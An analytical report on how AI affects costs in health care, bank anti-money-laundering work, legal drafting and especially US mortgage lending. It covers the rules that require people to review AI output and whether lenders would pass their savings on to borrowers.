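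AI has cut some costs. Congress's auditor, GAO (2026), cites a developer's account that its coding software saved the emergency departments of a five-hospital system more than $1 million a year. A tool that checks a request against the insurer's rules during the visit could also help both providers and insurers, by preventing disputes rather than speeding them up. Optum, part of the insurance group UnitedHealth, reported that a pilot with the Cleveland Clinic cut refusals caused by missing information by 68% and appeals by 88%. Those are the company's own results for a narrow set of prescriptions. AI could raise costs where doctors earn more for each additional service, according to *Why fee-for-service could push AI's health care costs up, not down* (Shryock, 2026), which quotes the Peterson institute's director, Caroline Pearson, as arguing that payment models will decide whether AI lowers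 costs.

### Money-laundering alerts

American banks must watch their customers' transactions and report suspicious ones to the Treasury. Traditional monitoring software applies fixed rules, such as flagging several cash deposits just under $10,000, the amount at which a bank has to file a separate report. Each alert goes to an analyst, who closes it or passes it to an investigator, who may then file a suspicious activity report.

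The Bank Policy Institute, a trade group for large banks, surveyed 19 of its members for *Getting to Effectiveness* (2018). In 2017 these banks reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed about 640,000 suspicious activity reports, so roughly 96% of alerts led to no report. They employed more than 14,000 people on this and related work and spent about $2.4 billion, or at most $150 per alert. Many of the reports probably led to nothing either, since banks that kept track said the authorities followed up on a median of 4%. The trade group was campaigning for lighter rules, but its alert figures are in line with what banks and software vendors usually quote. The burden looks smaller in a 2020 review by Congress's auditor, which found that 11 banks spent 0.4% to 2.4% of their operating expenses complying with the main anti-money-laundering law.

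Machine learning can rank money-laundering alerts better than fixed rules. In *Detecting money laundering transactions with machine learning* (2020), Jullum, Løland and colleagues trained a model on data from DNB, Norway's largest bank, and found that it outperformed the bank's existing method. They tested it on past transactions and didn't track what happened to analysts' jobs. In the best-known result from live use, HSBC and its supplier, Google, said in 2023 that a machine-learning system had cut alerts by more than 60% while finding two to four times as much suspicious activity. Their figures don't cover staff or spending.

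Sixty per cent fewer alerts doesn't mean 60% less work, as the American survey's totals show. Suppose, for illustration, that a false alarm takes an analyst 15 minutes and a case that ends in a report takes four hours.

| Situation | Alerts | Reports | False alarms | Hours of work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 16 million | 640,000 | 96% | 6.4 million |
| 60% fewer alerts, same reports | 6.4 million | 640,000 | 90% | 4.0 million |
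| 60% fewer alerts, twice the reports | 6.4 million | 1.28 million | 80% | 6.4 million |

With the same number of reports, work falls by 38%. If the system also finds twice as many suspicious cases, the bank needs as many hours as before, an example of compliance growing as it gets cheaper. The extra reports might help the police catch more criminals, but the bank's costs wouldn't fall. Generative AI could reduce the hours by drafting the reports, which takes most of the time in this example. Public figures that compare a bank's compliance staff or spending before and after AI are hard to find, and regulators don't appear to collect them in a usable form.

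### Legal work

Lawyers have run some of the best controlled experiments. For *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz gave 60 law students four tasks, some with GPT-4 and some without, and graded the work blind. With GPT-4, the students finished a client memo 12% faster and a contract 32% faster, and the gains on a legal complaint and part of an employee handbook fell in between. Quality improved only slightly and unevenly, and the weakest students gained the most.

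*AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2025) repeated the exercise with newer tools and 127 students. One group used o1-preview, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before it answers, and another used Vincent AI, a legal product that looks up sources. Both tools improved the quality and speed of work on most of the six tasks. On the tasks where AI clearly helped, quality per minute rose by about 34% to 140%. But o1-preview also increased the number of invented facts and citations, while students using Vincent AI made about as many such errors as those with no AI.

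Current models would probably do better, since both experiments used models that are now far behind. But a law firm may save less than these results suggest, because the students didn't have to answer to a client or a judge. A partner who signs a court filing has to read the cases it cites, and drafting and research are only part of a lawyer's day.

Neither experiment measured clients' bills. Many firms charge by the hour, so faster work lowers the bill only if the firm records fewer hours and doesn't raise its rates to make up the difference. A ten-hour job at $400 an hour costs the client $4,000. If AI cuts it to seven and a half hours, the bill falls to $3,000, but the firm could keep its revenue by charging $533 an hour or finding more work to do on the case. Thomson Reuters, which collects billing data from large American firms, found that their rates rose by more than 6% in 2024. Few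 firms had reorganised around AI by then, so the increase is little evidence of AI's effect, but there was no sign that clients were paying less. Cheaper drafting could also raise total spending on disputes, as with medical claims, if both sides file more motions and ask for more documents.

### Checking work that the software doesn't explain

In each of these fields, a person who answers for the result has to check what the AI produced. In *Explainability as a Compliance Requirement*, Shah, Hussein and colleagues (2025) interviewed ten engineers in regulated or safety-critical areas such as aerospace, cars, medical devices and telecoms, all of whom have used AI to turn written requirements into design diagrams. Shah and colleagues conclude that checking took three times longer than planned because the tools didn't explain their output.

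That figure matches one telecoms engineer's account of a design phase that was planned for two weeks but took nearly six because of manual checks. It isn't an average. None of the ten worked in a bank, a hospital or a law firm, and they used diagram tools that often misinterpreted specialist terms. In power engineering, for instance, a load balancer distributes electricity, but one tool treated the term as the kind that distributes internet traffic.

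The engineers' complaint is still relevant to other regulated work. They had to trace each part of a diagram back to the requirement that justified it, and one said double-checking took longer than doing the work by hand. Three of the ten had stopped using the tools. The engineers most wanted a link from each part to the sentence it was based on.

Abridge's scribe similarly lets a doctor select any part of a note and see the matching passage of the transcript. In Aslim and colleagues' study, doctors kept 80% to 90% of the AI's text unchanged and accepted more of it as they gained experience. That could mean checking had become quick, or doctors had stopped checking carefully. The difference matters because UCLA's doctors still noticed occasional serious errors.

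The table sets the fields side by side. Health care has two rows because evidence on notes is much stronger than evidence on claims.

| Field | Time saved per task | Cost per unit | Total spending | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical notes | 1–2 minutes per emergency visit; up to about 20 minutes per clinic day | Lower where AI replaces human scribes; otherwise unclear | Billing up by roughly $170–$250 per adopting clinician a month at Medicare rates | Good on time (two small randomised trials); moderate on billing |
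| Prior authorisation and claims | No independent measurement | Probably lower for each side before software costs | No evidence of a fall; likely upward pressure | Weak: workshop accounts and companies' own pilots |
| Money-laundering alerts | 60% fewer alerts at one bank; hours not published | At most about $150 per alert in 2017; no later figure | No before-and-after figures | Weak: companies' own results and one test on past data |
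| Legal drafting and research | 12–32% with GPT-4 | Fewer hours per document, but hourly rates rising | No measured fall in client bills | Good on speed among students; almost none on bills |

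## What do the rules let AI do?

Doctors, bank analysts and lawyers check AI's work partly because the law requires it and partly because their employers want them to. A firm can save money by dropping its own checks once it trusts the software, but it can't drop the ones the law requires. Most of these rules are older than generative AI, and American regulators changed several of them in 2025 and 2026.

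If a rule forbids a use of AI, the firm gets none of the saving from it. If a rule requires a person to be involved, some of the labour cost stays however good the software becomes. Duties to give reasons or keep records add costs that are often about the same for small and large firms. Where a rule only makes the firm liable for mistakes, the firm decides how much to check the AI's work.

### Forbidden uses

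Outright bans are rare, though an Illinois law signed in August 2025 bars companies from offering therapy through AI. Licensed therapists can still use AI for administrative work, but it can't make treatment decisions or treat clients, so the cost of a therapist's time remains.

American mortgage law has no ban of that kind. Sales make up the largest part of a lender's costs, and the rule that most restricts savings there limits how lenders pay loan officers. Regulation Z, which implements the federal Truth in Lending Act, forbids basing a loan officer's pay on a loan's terms, such as its interest rate. Before this rule, some officers earned more by steering borrowers into expensive loans.

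A lender can still pay a salary, an hourly wage or a fixed percentage of the amount lent, so it could cut its commission from 100 basis points to 60 when AI takes over part of the officer's work, as long as the cut doesn't depend on the terms of each loan. But an officer generally can't give up part of a commission to win one borrower. Suppose a borrower who wants $342,000 has a rival offer that is $1,000 cheaper. An officer due $3,420 might accept $2,420 rather than lose the loan, but the lender has to fund the discount some other way. Sales costs can fall only when lenders rewrite their pay plans, which is slower than negotiating each loan.

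### Work that needs a licensed person

The SAFE Act's licensing rules apply to individuals who take mortgage applications and negotiate terms for pay. Chrisman Commentary's *How Does Agentic AI in Mortgage Origination Meet Safe Act Standards* (2026) lists the requirements, including fingerprints, a background check and yearly training, and concludes that AI agents don't qualify. This is an industry commentator's interpretation, not a court ruling, but software probably can't meet the fingerprint requirement.

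Clerical work needs no licence, so software can collect and sort a borrower's documents. It is less clear whether software can do tasks that fall between clerical and licensed work, such as a chatbot explaining the difference between a 15-year and a 30-year loan. Lenders also differ on pre-approval letters. The Texas Department of Savings and Mortgage Lending's *AI and Blockchain in the Mortgage Industry* (2025), a presentation on the regulator's website, describes software that drafts the letters for a loan officer to review, while Rocket issues them without an officer's help.

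The SAFE Act's licensing rule needn't keep sales expensive. Independent lenders spend $7,330 on selling each retail loan. If a lender paid licensed staff $100 an hour and each closed loan took three half-hour conversations, their time would cost $150, and the Act doesn't require the rest of the spending.

Appraisers need a licence too, but the government may reduce the amount of appraisal work required for a loan. A presidential order in March 2026 urged regulators to consider wider use of AI valuation tools, according to Cooley's *Executive Order Seeks to Expand Access to Mortgage Credit*. Borrowers would get most of any saving.

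California has a similar rule for health insurance. Under a state law in force since January 2025, only a doctor or another qualified, licensed professional can refuse, delay or change care on the grounds that it isn't medically necessary. Insurers can use AI to sort requests, and the law doesn't stop them from approving requests automatically. The law doesn't apply to the many employers that pay their workers' medical bills themselves, because federal law governs their health plans.

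Requiring a doctor for refusals adds relatively little to an insurer's costs. If an insurer refuses 10% of requests and a doctor spends 15 minutes on each refusal at $200 an hour, the doctor's time costs $50 per refusal, or $5 per request on average. Insurers now spend $40 to $50 on each round of a request. The doctor's time would cost ten times as much if the law also required a doctor for approvals. Neither the California law nor the SAFE Act specifies how long the licensed person must spend, so a firm could comply cheaply by rushing, which would give patients or borrowers little protection.

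### Reasons and records

Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, generally gives a lender 30 days from a completed application to send its decision, and a rejected applicant is entitled to specific reasons. The lender can't just say that the applicant failed its internal standards or scored too low. If a model rejected someone because of irregular bank deposits, a notice that lists "insufficient income" as the reason breaks the rule.

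In a 2022 circular, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) told lenders that using a complex algorithm did not excuse vague reasons for denying credit, according to the law firm Krieg DeVault. A 2023 CFPB circular dealt with lenders that tick a box on the bureau's sample form when none of the listed reasons fits. CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* shows that the bureau withdrew the 2022 circular on 12 May 2025, and WBK's *Federal Regulatory Developments* reports that it withdrew several documents on AI and denial notices. Lenders must still give specific reasons, because that duty comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B.

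The duty to give reasons makes it risky to let a language model decide who gets a loan, but it does little to limit the use of AI for paperwork. A lender can have a generative model read the tax returns and leave the decision to a statistical system whose factors the lender can list. This gives up very little of the savings, because automated underwriting has made the decision itself cheap for decades.

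Regulation B did change in another respect on 21 July 2026, when the CFPB dropped the "effects test", also called disparate impact, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). Under that test, a lender could break the law with a policy that shut out one group far more than others, even if nobody intended it. A model that penalises certain postcodes might do this by accident. Best Law Firms' *Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac Set New AI Standards for Mortgage Lenders* (2026) notes that lenders still face such claims under the Fair Housing Act, some state laws, and their contracts with Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. A mortgage lender that stopped testing its models for bias would therefore take on a large risk to save a little money.

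Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac now have the most detailed AI requirements in American mortgage lending. These are contract terms, not laws, but lenders must accept them to sell loans to either company. The table uses the comparison in Cooley's *Fannie Mae Issues AI/ML Governance Framework for Sellers and Servicers* (2026).

| | Fannie Mae | Freddie Mac |
|---|---|---|
| In force since | 6 August 2026 | 3 March 2026 |
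| Written policies | A named owner reviews them at least once a year | Senior management approves them |
| Testing | The lender manages risk according to its own tolerance | Regular audits against two published security standards, and monitoring for bias and falling performance |
| Losses caused by the lender's AI | Nothing specific to AI | The lender must cover Freddie Mac's losses |

Fannie Mae's *Governance framework on use of artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026) also requires lenders to hold their vendors to standards at least as protective as their own. If Fannie Mae asks, a lender must disclose which kinds of AI it uses, for what purpose and with what safeguards. As issued in April, the letter didn't require a person to review each file. Fannie Mae updated the letter on 21 October, according to its *Selling Policy Communications*, so lenders need the later version.

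Most of this work is a fixed cost, so it burdens small lenders most. However, Freddie Mac's *Bulletin 2025-16* (2025) should save lenders some work. It lets them load the company's guide into their own generative AI tools, so staff can ask a question instead of searching through chapters.

European rules are stricter about the decision itself. The EU AI Act treats software that assesses people's creditworthiness as high-risk, unless its purpose is to detect fraud. Its makers must document and test it, and lenders must keep logs, assign trained people to oversee it and tell applicants about it. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and the European Parliament and the member states' governments then backed a new date of 2 December 2027.

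The EU AI Act generally exempts tools that do a narrow procedural task, such as turning documents into structured data, unless they profile people. A European lender could therefore automate much of its document reading with far fewer duties than if it automated lending decisions. American rules have much the same effect.

### When the firm carries the risk

American bank regulators have left most choices about generative AI to the banks. On 17 April 2026 they replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk, the danger that a bank loses money by relying on a faulty or misused model. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) covers methods that use statistical, economic or financial theory to produce estimates. This includes systems that predict default or rank money-laundering alerts by statistical risk. It probably doesn't include programs that only apply fixed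 rules, as Countrywide's CLUES did.

The guidance excludes generative AI and agentic AI, which carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision, because both are changing quickly. It tells banks to choose controls for these systems through their own risk management. It sets no enforceable standards even for the models it covers, though regulators can still act if poor management of a model leads to unsafe practices or breaks a law.

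The OCC, which supervises national banks, says in *Model Risk Management* (2026) that regulators plan to ask banks how they use generative AI. In July, *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), from the consultancy CRA, still described that request as planned. An opinion piece in American Banker (2026) complains that bankers have to work out the controls themselves. Choosing their own controls could make AI cheaper for banks to use, but a cautious bank may do more than a clear rule would have required.

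The federal guidance doesn't apply to independent mortgage banks, which answer to state regulators. Those regulators now have a shared framework for examining firms' use of AI. According to Cooley's *Artificial intelligence*, the framework is optional and creates no new legal duties. But a lender that knows what examiners will ask is likely to prepare for those questions.

### What 20 minutes of review costs

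If a licensed person spent 20 minutes reviewing every AI-prepared file, each review would cost an independent lender about $37, because fulfilment labour costs about $110 an hour including overheads. Since 69% of retail applications close, the reviews would cost about $53 per closed loan. That is 0.4% of the $12,209 it costs to make the loan, and about 4% of the $1,221 a lender would save by halving its fulfilment costs. Even at $200 an hour, the reviews would cost only $97 per closed loan.

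Longer reviews are a bigger problem. The software firm Indecomm claims in an advertisement in Mortgage News Daily's *Non-Agency U/W, Borrower Retention, AI Governance Tools* that AI cut its own pre-funding reviews from up to two hours to about 15 minutes. It also describes lenders whose auditors redo everything the software checked. A two-hour review of every file would cost about $320 per closed loan, or a quarter of the saving.

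A lender could review only a sample of files if the software made few enough mistakes. Reviewing every file is worth the money when the error rate is above:

break-even error rate = review cost per closed loan ÷ (share of errors the reviewer catches × average loss from a missed error)

Most errors never cost the lender anything. The table assumes the reviewer catches 80% of errors and a lender loses $50,000 on each loan it has to buy back. The last column shows how many files in a row a lender would have to check without finding an error to be 95% confident that the true rate is below the break-even rate. It uses the standard shortcut of dividing 3 by the break-even rate.

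| Chance that a missed error leads to a buyback | Average loss per missed error | Break-even error rate | Error-free files needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $500 | 13% (1 in 8) | 23 |
| 5% | $2,500 | 2.7% (1 in 38) | 113 |
| 20% | $10,000 | 0.7% (1 in 150) | about 450 |
| 100% | $50,000 | 0.13% (1 in 750) | about 2,260 |

The 5% row is probably closest to normal conditions. Over the long run, lenders bought back about one loan in 290, so if one loan in 20 has a serious error, about 7% of those errors lead to a buyback. At that rate, a lender whose software makes a serious error in fewer than about one file in 40 could check a sample of files instead of all of them. Checking a tenth of the files would cost about $5 per closed loan and save $48.

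A lender worried about a repeat of 2007 would use one of the lower rows, where sampling is much harder to justify. The average independent lender handles roughly 10,500 applications a year, so it could check 2,260 files in about 11 weeks. A lender that closes 1,000 loans a year would need about 19 months, and it would have to start again whenever the vendor changed the model.

Software also repeats its mistakes more consistently than people do. A model that misreads one payroll company's layout will do so in every file that contains it, whereas a tired processor might misread a single pay stub. Even a small sample should reveal a repeated error like this, although the lender may have sold dozens of bad loans by then. It would make sense to keep sampling permanently and to review every file of the types that most often contain errors, such as those of self-employed borrowers.

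Lenders already sample loans for quality control, and Freddie Mac tells them in its bulletin to use fraud trends to choose some of those loans. Sampling isn't an option where the law requires a licensed person in every case, as with negotiating a mortgage or, in California, refusing care.

### Precautions that no rule requires

Firms often do more than the rules require. In 2025 the OCC told community banks that its guidance had never required them to validate their models every year, presumably because some banks had thought it did. The table separates the main requirements for American mortgages from extra precautions that a firm could reconsider.

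| Task | What the rules require | Precautions beyond that |
|---|---|---|
| Checking income and assets | A good-faith judgement based on reliable records | A person rereads every document |
| Dealing with borrowers | A licensed or registered person negotiates the terms | A loan officer answers every message |
| Refusing a loan | Specific and accurate reasons | A ban on AI anywhere in the file |
| Running a bank's models | Safe management and compliance with the law | Yearly validation of every model |
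| Selling loans to Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac | Policies and control of vendors, plus audits for Freddie Mac | A person signs off every AI output |

One sensible extra precaution is to decide in advance which records to keep. Best Law Firms recommends this because a vendor's system may delete prompts and outputs by default, and the lender may later need them in a lawsuit. MISMO (2026), the mortgage industry's standards body, released a toolkit for AI governance in June 2026 that covers policies, controls and oversight. Lenders don't have to use it, but examiners and loan buyers could come to expect it.

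The most expensive precaution is probably having a person reread every document, which no federal mortgage rule requires. Lenders that remain liable for errors are unlikely to stop doing this until they have measured their software's error rate.

### What lenders and consumer advocates want

On 10 June 2026 the Mortgage Bankers Association published a white paper, written by the law firm Orrick, on how federal law applies to AI. The paper calls for a single framework based on broad principles, with human oversight, testing and documentation, and says that the SAFE Act and Regulation Z leave lenders unsure what they may do (Wolak, 2026, *MBA white paper urges unified AI framework for mortgage lenders*). The lenders' trade group is therefore asking for clearer rules about people's role in AI-assisted lending, not for permission to remove people from it.

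The trade group mainly worries that every state will write its own rules. MBA Newslink's *MBA Releases New White Paper on AI Framework, Best Practices* quotes one member who fears that "fifty different states will regulate us in fifty different ways" and says the industry should develop the framework itself. Clark (2026), in *MBA Calls for Industry-Specific AI Framework*, reports that the group wants a federal framework. Only a federal law or regulation could override state rules, so an industry framework would help mainly by persuading states not to add their own.

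State laws on AI differ. The Mortgage Bankers Association's *State Artificial Intelligence Law and the Real Estate Finance Industry* (2026) lists two that have passed, in Colorado and Texas. Colorado's 2024 law, as passed, required firms to take reasonable care to prevent AI from discriminating, even unintentionally, in decisions such as lending. The state has since delayed the law's start date. Texas's 2025 law bans building or using AI with the intent to discriminate.

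A state law meant for chatbots could also add duties to many mortgages if it defines AI broadly. According to the Mortgage Bankers Association's page for its white paper *Examining Artificial Intelligence (AI)-Powered Mortgage Through the Lens of Federal Law*, broad definitions of AI include the underwriting systems Desktop Underwriter and Loan Prospector, which many mortgages go through.

Consumer advocates look to state laws for protection that federal agencies are withdrawing. In 2025, Congress considered a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. Consumer groups opposed the ban because no federal law would have replaced the state laws, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. The National Consumer Law Center, which advocates for low-income consumers, has published a paper on the "continued vitality" of 67 documents the CFPB withdrew, including its 2022 circular on denials by algorithm.

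Advocates also objected to the change to Regulation B. The CFPB received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, but adopted the rule as proposed, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026). The case for the effects test is stronger for AI than for human underwriters, because a model has no intent to prove and can reproduce past discrimination from its data. Lenders reply that the test holds them responsible for statistical gaps they didn't cause.

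There is little evidence on what the patchwork costs. Enkhtaivan and Uwaoma (2026), in *The Challenges of Balancing AI Compliance and Technological Innovations in Critical Sectors*, reviewed 45 articles and identified fragmented rules and heavy burdens on smaller firms as common problems, but did not estimate the cost of either. Suppose a lender works in 20 states and each one requires a yearly report that takes $10,000 of staff time. The $200,000 total would be about $27 per loan at the average independent lender, half the cost of the 20-minute review. At a lender that closes 1,000 loans a year, it would be $200 per loan, nearly four times the cost of the review.

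## If costs fall, who keeps the savings?

A lender that halved its fulfilment costs with AI would save about $786 per loan after paying for the software and for staff to check its work. No rule would require the lender to pass this saving on to the borrower. It could keep the money as profit, pay its loan officers more or spend it on advertising.

Pass-through is the share of a cost saving that reaches customers as lower prices:

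pass-through = fall in price ÷ fall in cost

Suppose twenty lenders offer the same mortgage, borrowers always take the cheapest offer, and a new tool saves every lender $800 per loan. A lender that kept its old price would lose its customers, so the price falls by $800 and pass-through is 100%.

Suppose a town has only one lender, which spends $11,000 to make each loan. Nobody there will pay more than $15,000 for a mortgage, and each $100 cut in the price below that adds the same number of borrowers. The lender earns the most by charging halfway between its cost and $15,000, which is $13,000. If its cost falls by $800 to $10,200, its most profitable price is $12,600. Borrowers get $400 of the $800 saving, so pass-through is 50%.

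Who keeps the savings also depends on how many lenders have the new tool. The table extends the example of the one-lender town to several lenders, using a standard economic model in which each lender decides how many loans to make.

| Lenders in the market | Pass-through if all of them save | Pass-through if only one saves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 67% | 33% |
| 5 | 83% | 17% |
| 10 | 91% | 9% |

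In a competitive market, the first lenders to use AI well should keep most of what they save, and borrowers should gain as other lenders catch up.

### What happened when lenders' fees changed

The most direct evidence on how much of a cost change mortgage lenders pass on to borrowers comes from guarantee fees, which Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac charge lenders for covering losses when borrowers default. In May 2023 the two companies raised these fees for some kinds of loan and cut them for others. *Cost Pass-Through and Mortgage Credit* (Kalda, Pearson and Sovich, 2024) compares how the prices of the different kinds of loan then changed.

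Lenders passed on about 99% of fee changes on average, but they raised prices by slightly more than the fee increases and passed on only about 70% of the cuts. They also passed on slightly less where they faced less competition, although that difference wasn't statistically significant.

If borrowers received 70% of the $786, they would get about $550. That is probably optimistic for the first few years, because the fee cuts reached every lender at once, while savings from AI will reach some lenders long before others.

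Even if lenders passed on the full $786, borrowers would find it hard to notice. It is 0.23% of the average independent lender's retail loan of $342,037. At the conversion rate in Kalda and colleagues' example, that equals about 0.07 percentage points of interest, or roughly $20 a month at first. Lenders usually quote rates in steps of an eighth of a point, so many borrowers would see a slightly smaller upfront fee instead of a lower rate.

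### Busy lenders charge more

Lenders that sell their loans act as middlemen between borrowers and investors. *The Time‐Varying Price of Financial Intermediation in the Mortgage Market* (Fuster, Lo and Willen, 2024) uses pricing data to measure what lenders charge for this service. The price rose sharply when demand for mortgages increased, because lenders could handle only so many applications. As a result, lenders passed on less of the benefit when the Federal Reserve bought mortgage securities to make borrowing cheaper.

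The price also trended upwards between 2008 and 2014. Li and Zhou cite an increase of roughly 30% between 2011 and 2014. Fuster, Lo and Willen think a heavier legal and regulatory burden probably caused the trend. The timing fits, but measured compliance costs explain only a small part of the rise in lenders' spending.

Better software doesn't seem to have made these price surges smaller in the boom of 2020 and 2021, although it ought to, since it could let lenders take on more loans without hiring. Fuster, Hizmo and colleagues (2021) found in *How Resilient Is Mortgage Credit Supply?* that lenders' markups rose more than twice as much as expected from earlier booms. Online lenders expanded hardly any faster than other independents, which is less encouraging than the earlier finding that their closing times lengthened less when applications surged.

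This boom was unusual because the pandemic disrupted the licensing of new loan officers. Existing officers were busier and better paid, so some of the money went to staff. The study found little sign that lenders were exploiting a lack of competition. Borrowers searched for mortgages at least as actively as usual, and local markets became less concentrated once the boom began.

AI could therefore help borrowers even if it barely lowered the average cost of a loan. Lenders' revenue per loan rose by nearly $2,800 in 2020. If AI had prevented a third of that rise by letting lenders handle the extra applications, borrowers would have paid about $930 less per loan, which is more than the whole saving from halving fulfilment costs. But software can't hold a loan officer's licence, so lenders could still run short of people to negotiate the loans.

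### What a thin margin means

The table sets lenders' revenue beside their cost, using the Mortgage Bankers Association's annual figures. Revenue for 2008 is cost plus profit.

| Per loan | 2008 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $5,022 | $11,520 | $11,879 |
| Cost | $4,717 | $11,076 | $11,094 |
| Profit | $305 | $443 | $785 |

In 2025, lenders kept 6.6% of their revenue as profit. If they had made no profit, the average loan would have been only $785 cheaper, so a large fall in price has to come from lower costs.

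Lenders might not pass on a future saving, even though their margin is thin. If the cost per loan fell by $786 and the price stayed the same, profit per loan would double to $1,571, about 50% above the average of $1,031 since 2008. Competition might push profit back down, but lenders could compete by spending more rather than by cutting prices. Commissions and advertising count as costs, so a lender that spent its savings to win customers from rivals would still report a thin margin.

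Lenders passed on the earlier cost increases in full. Between 2008 and 2025, the cost per loan rose by $6,377 and revenue per loan by about $6,860. They did the same when guarantee fees rose, but this is little evidence of how they would respond if costs fell.

Profits also vary too much for a single year's figures to show who kept the savings. Lenders earned $727 per loan in the first quarter of 2026, after losing $28 per loan a year earlier, according to Milliman's *Mortgage market and housing trends Q1 2026*. That swing is about as large as the saving from halving fulfilment costs, so finding out who kept the saving would take several years of data or a comparison between lenders.

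### Different prices for the same loan

Lenders can keep more of their savings when borrowers don't compare prices. In 2015 the CFPB reported that nearly half of home buyers seriously considered only one lender. More may be comparing now, since lenders say the share of applications that become loans is falling partly because people apply to several lenders and pick one.

Bhutta, Fuster and Hizmo (2020), in *Paying Too Much?*, compared similar borrowers who took out identical loans in the same market on the same day. Borrowers at the 90th percentile of interest rates paid 54 basis points more than those at the 10th. On the average loan, that gap is equivalent to about $6,500 in upfront fees, more than eight times the saving that would come from halving fulfilment costs.

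Lasting differences in what lenders charge explained little of this gap. Rates varied considerably even among the customers of a single loan officer. Another version of the paper found that a quarter of borrowers with government-insured loans, who tend to be first-time buyers on lower incomes, paid at least 45 basis points more than the median rate available to them. That is equivalent to about $5,400 upfront.

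Fuster, Bhutta and Hizmo (2026) report that borrowers who knew more about mortgages and shopped around got noticeably better rates. This may not be cause and effect, since people who shop around may also be better organised or bargain harder. They also found no evidence that borrowers with expensive loans had a better experience, which makes it harder to argue that the extra money paid for better service.

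Average margins can be thin despite these price gaps because overpriced loans make up for cheap ones, and because lenders may spend part of the extra money on commissions and marketing. The gaps suggest that many borrowers would not notice if their lender kept its savings from AI.

### Large lenders, small lenders and banks

Keefe, Bruyette and Woods, an investment bank that specialises in financial companies, argued in July 2026 that AI would cut mortgage lenders' costs and closing times, favour large lenders and speed up consolidation (reported in Wolak 2026, *AI likely to strengthen large mortgage lenders, not disrupt industry*). This is plausible because governance and new systems cost small lenders more per loan.

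The national mortgage market could lose many lenders before weaker competition became a problem. S&P Global's *Top mortgage lenders post big gains in 2025 as originations grow* (2026) puts UWM's share of the amount lent in 2025 at 6.83%, Rocket's at 4.83% and JPMorgan Chase's at 2.75%. Antitrust agencies measure concentration by adding up the squares of firms' market shares. Even if every lender other than UWM were as large as Rocket, the total would be just under 500, and American agencies call a market highly concentrated only above 1,800. Lenders' power over price seems to come mostly from borrowers who don't compare offers, rather than from a shortage of lenders.

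Li and Zhou's model of the industry instead covers competition between banks and non-banks, including the independents. Each lender in the model pays the same upfront cost for new technology, so only the more productive lenders, which are also larger, find it worthwhile. In the model's projections for 2024 to 2033, banks stop losing market share if demand stays as weak as it was from 2010 to 2018 and bank rules stay as tight as in 2023. If demand stays that weak but the rules ease gradually to their 2018 level by 2033, non-banks lose share, including the online specialists, even though they keep their technological lead.

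Early figures are mixed. Independent mortgage banks raised their share of lending to 57.8% in 2025, according to American Banker's *Largest lenders generate 20% of total mortgage volume*. But large banks' lending grew by double digits in the second quarter of 2026, and *Mortgage Volumes Point to Bank Share Gains in Q2* (Nunes, 2026) reports that analysts at Keefe, Bruyette and Woods took this as a sign that banks may be regaining market share. Rocket, a non-bank, lent $49.1 billion that quarter, its most profitable in four years, according to EMARKETER's *Rocket Mortgage’s gains in a challenging market raise the stakes for banks*. One quarter is too short to test a ten-year projection.

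The model can't predict who keeps the savings, because its assumptions determine the answer. In the model, borrowers rarely switch lenders, so a lender that raises its price by 1% loses only about 2% of its loans. The most profitable price is then always the same multiple of the cost of making one more loan. A 10% fall in that cost therefore lowers the price by 10%, whether or not real lenders would do the same.

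### KPMG's audit fee

KPMG, one of the four largest accounting firms, has shown how an expert customer can bargain over savings from AI. Grant Thornton UK audits KPMG International, the umbrella organisation for KPMG's national firms. In 2025 KPMG International told Grant Thornton to pass on its savings from AI and threatened to replace it if it didn't lower its fee significantly, according to people familiar with the talks quoted in The Irish Times' *KPMG pressed its auditor to pass on AI cost savings* (2026). The fee fell 14%, from $416,000 for the 2024 audit to $357,000 for 2025. KPMG International would have paid in sterling, so the cut in pounds may have been slightly different.

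Besides citing AI, KPMG argued that its accounts were fairly simple and that Grant Thornton, after several years, knew them well enough to work faster. Nobody outside Grant Thornton knows how much AI saved on the audit, so the share of those savings passed on to KPMG could have been anywhere from a small fraction to more than 100%. It would exceed 100% if the firm gave up some profit to keep the client.

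Other audit customers don't seem to have done as well. Ideagen Audit Analytics, which tracks companies' disclosures, found that average audit fees had risen over the previous year in all but one of the European countries it surveyed. KPMG takes a different position on the audits it sells. It told the Financial Times, which first reported the story, that AI systems also cost money to develop and run, and that AI's most likely effect on audits would be to improve their quality.

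KPMG International knew what an audit involves, bought one every year and could credibly threaten to switch auditors. Most home buyers take out only a few mortgages in their lives and may be rushing to meet a closing date.

### AI that shops for the borrower

An AI agent could give an ordinary borrower some of KPMG's advantages. It could collect the borrower's documents once, send the six facts that trigger a Loan Estimate to five lenders, and compare the standard forms that come back within three business days. If it moved a borrower from one of the most expensive loans on the market to one of the cheapest, it would save that person far more than lenders are likely to save by automating their paperwork.

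There don't seem to be any public figures on how many borrowers use such agents. WTOP's *No Broker, No Bank, No Problem* (2026) discusses how AI could turn mortgages into a self-service product, but it also relies on results from Zest AI, whose software helps lenders decide whom to approve. *About half of consumers are OK with AI having the final say* (Bond, 2026) describes a survey by the lender Lower, in which about half of consumers said they would accept AI making the final decision on their application. The survey measured attitudes towards the lender's AI, and borrowers who trust it may feel less need to compare the lender's offer with others.

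AI agents that only compare mortgage offers should face fewer legal obstacles than ones that negotiate, since negotiating mortgage terms for pay requires a licence. But if such an agent were free to use, its maker couldn't simply collect a fee from the lender it recommends, because federal law bans payments for referring mortgage customers.

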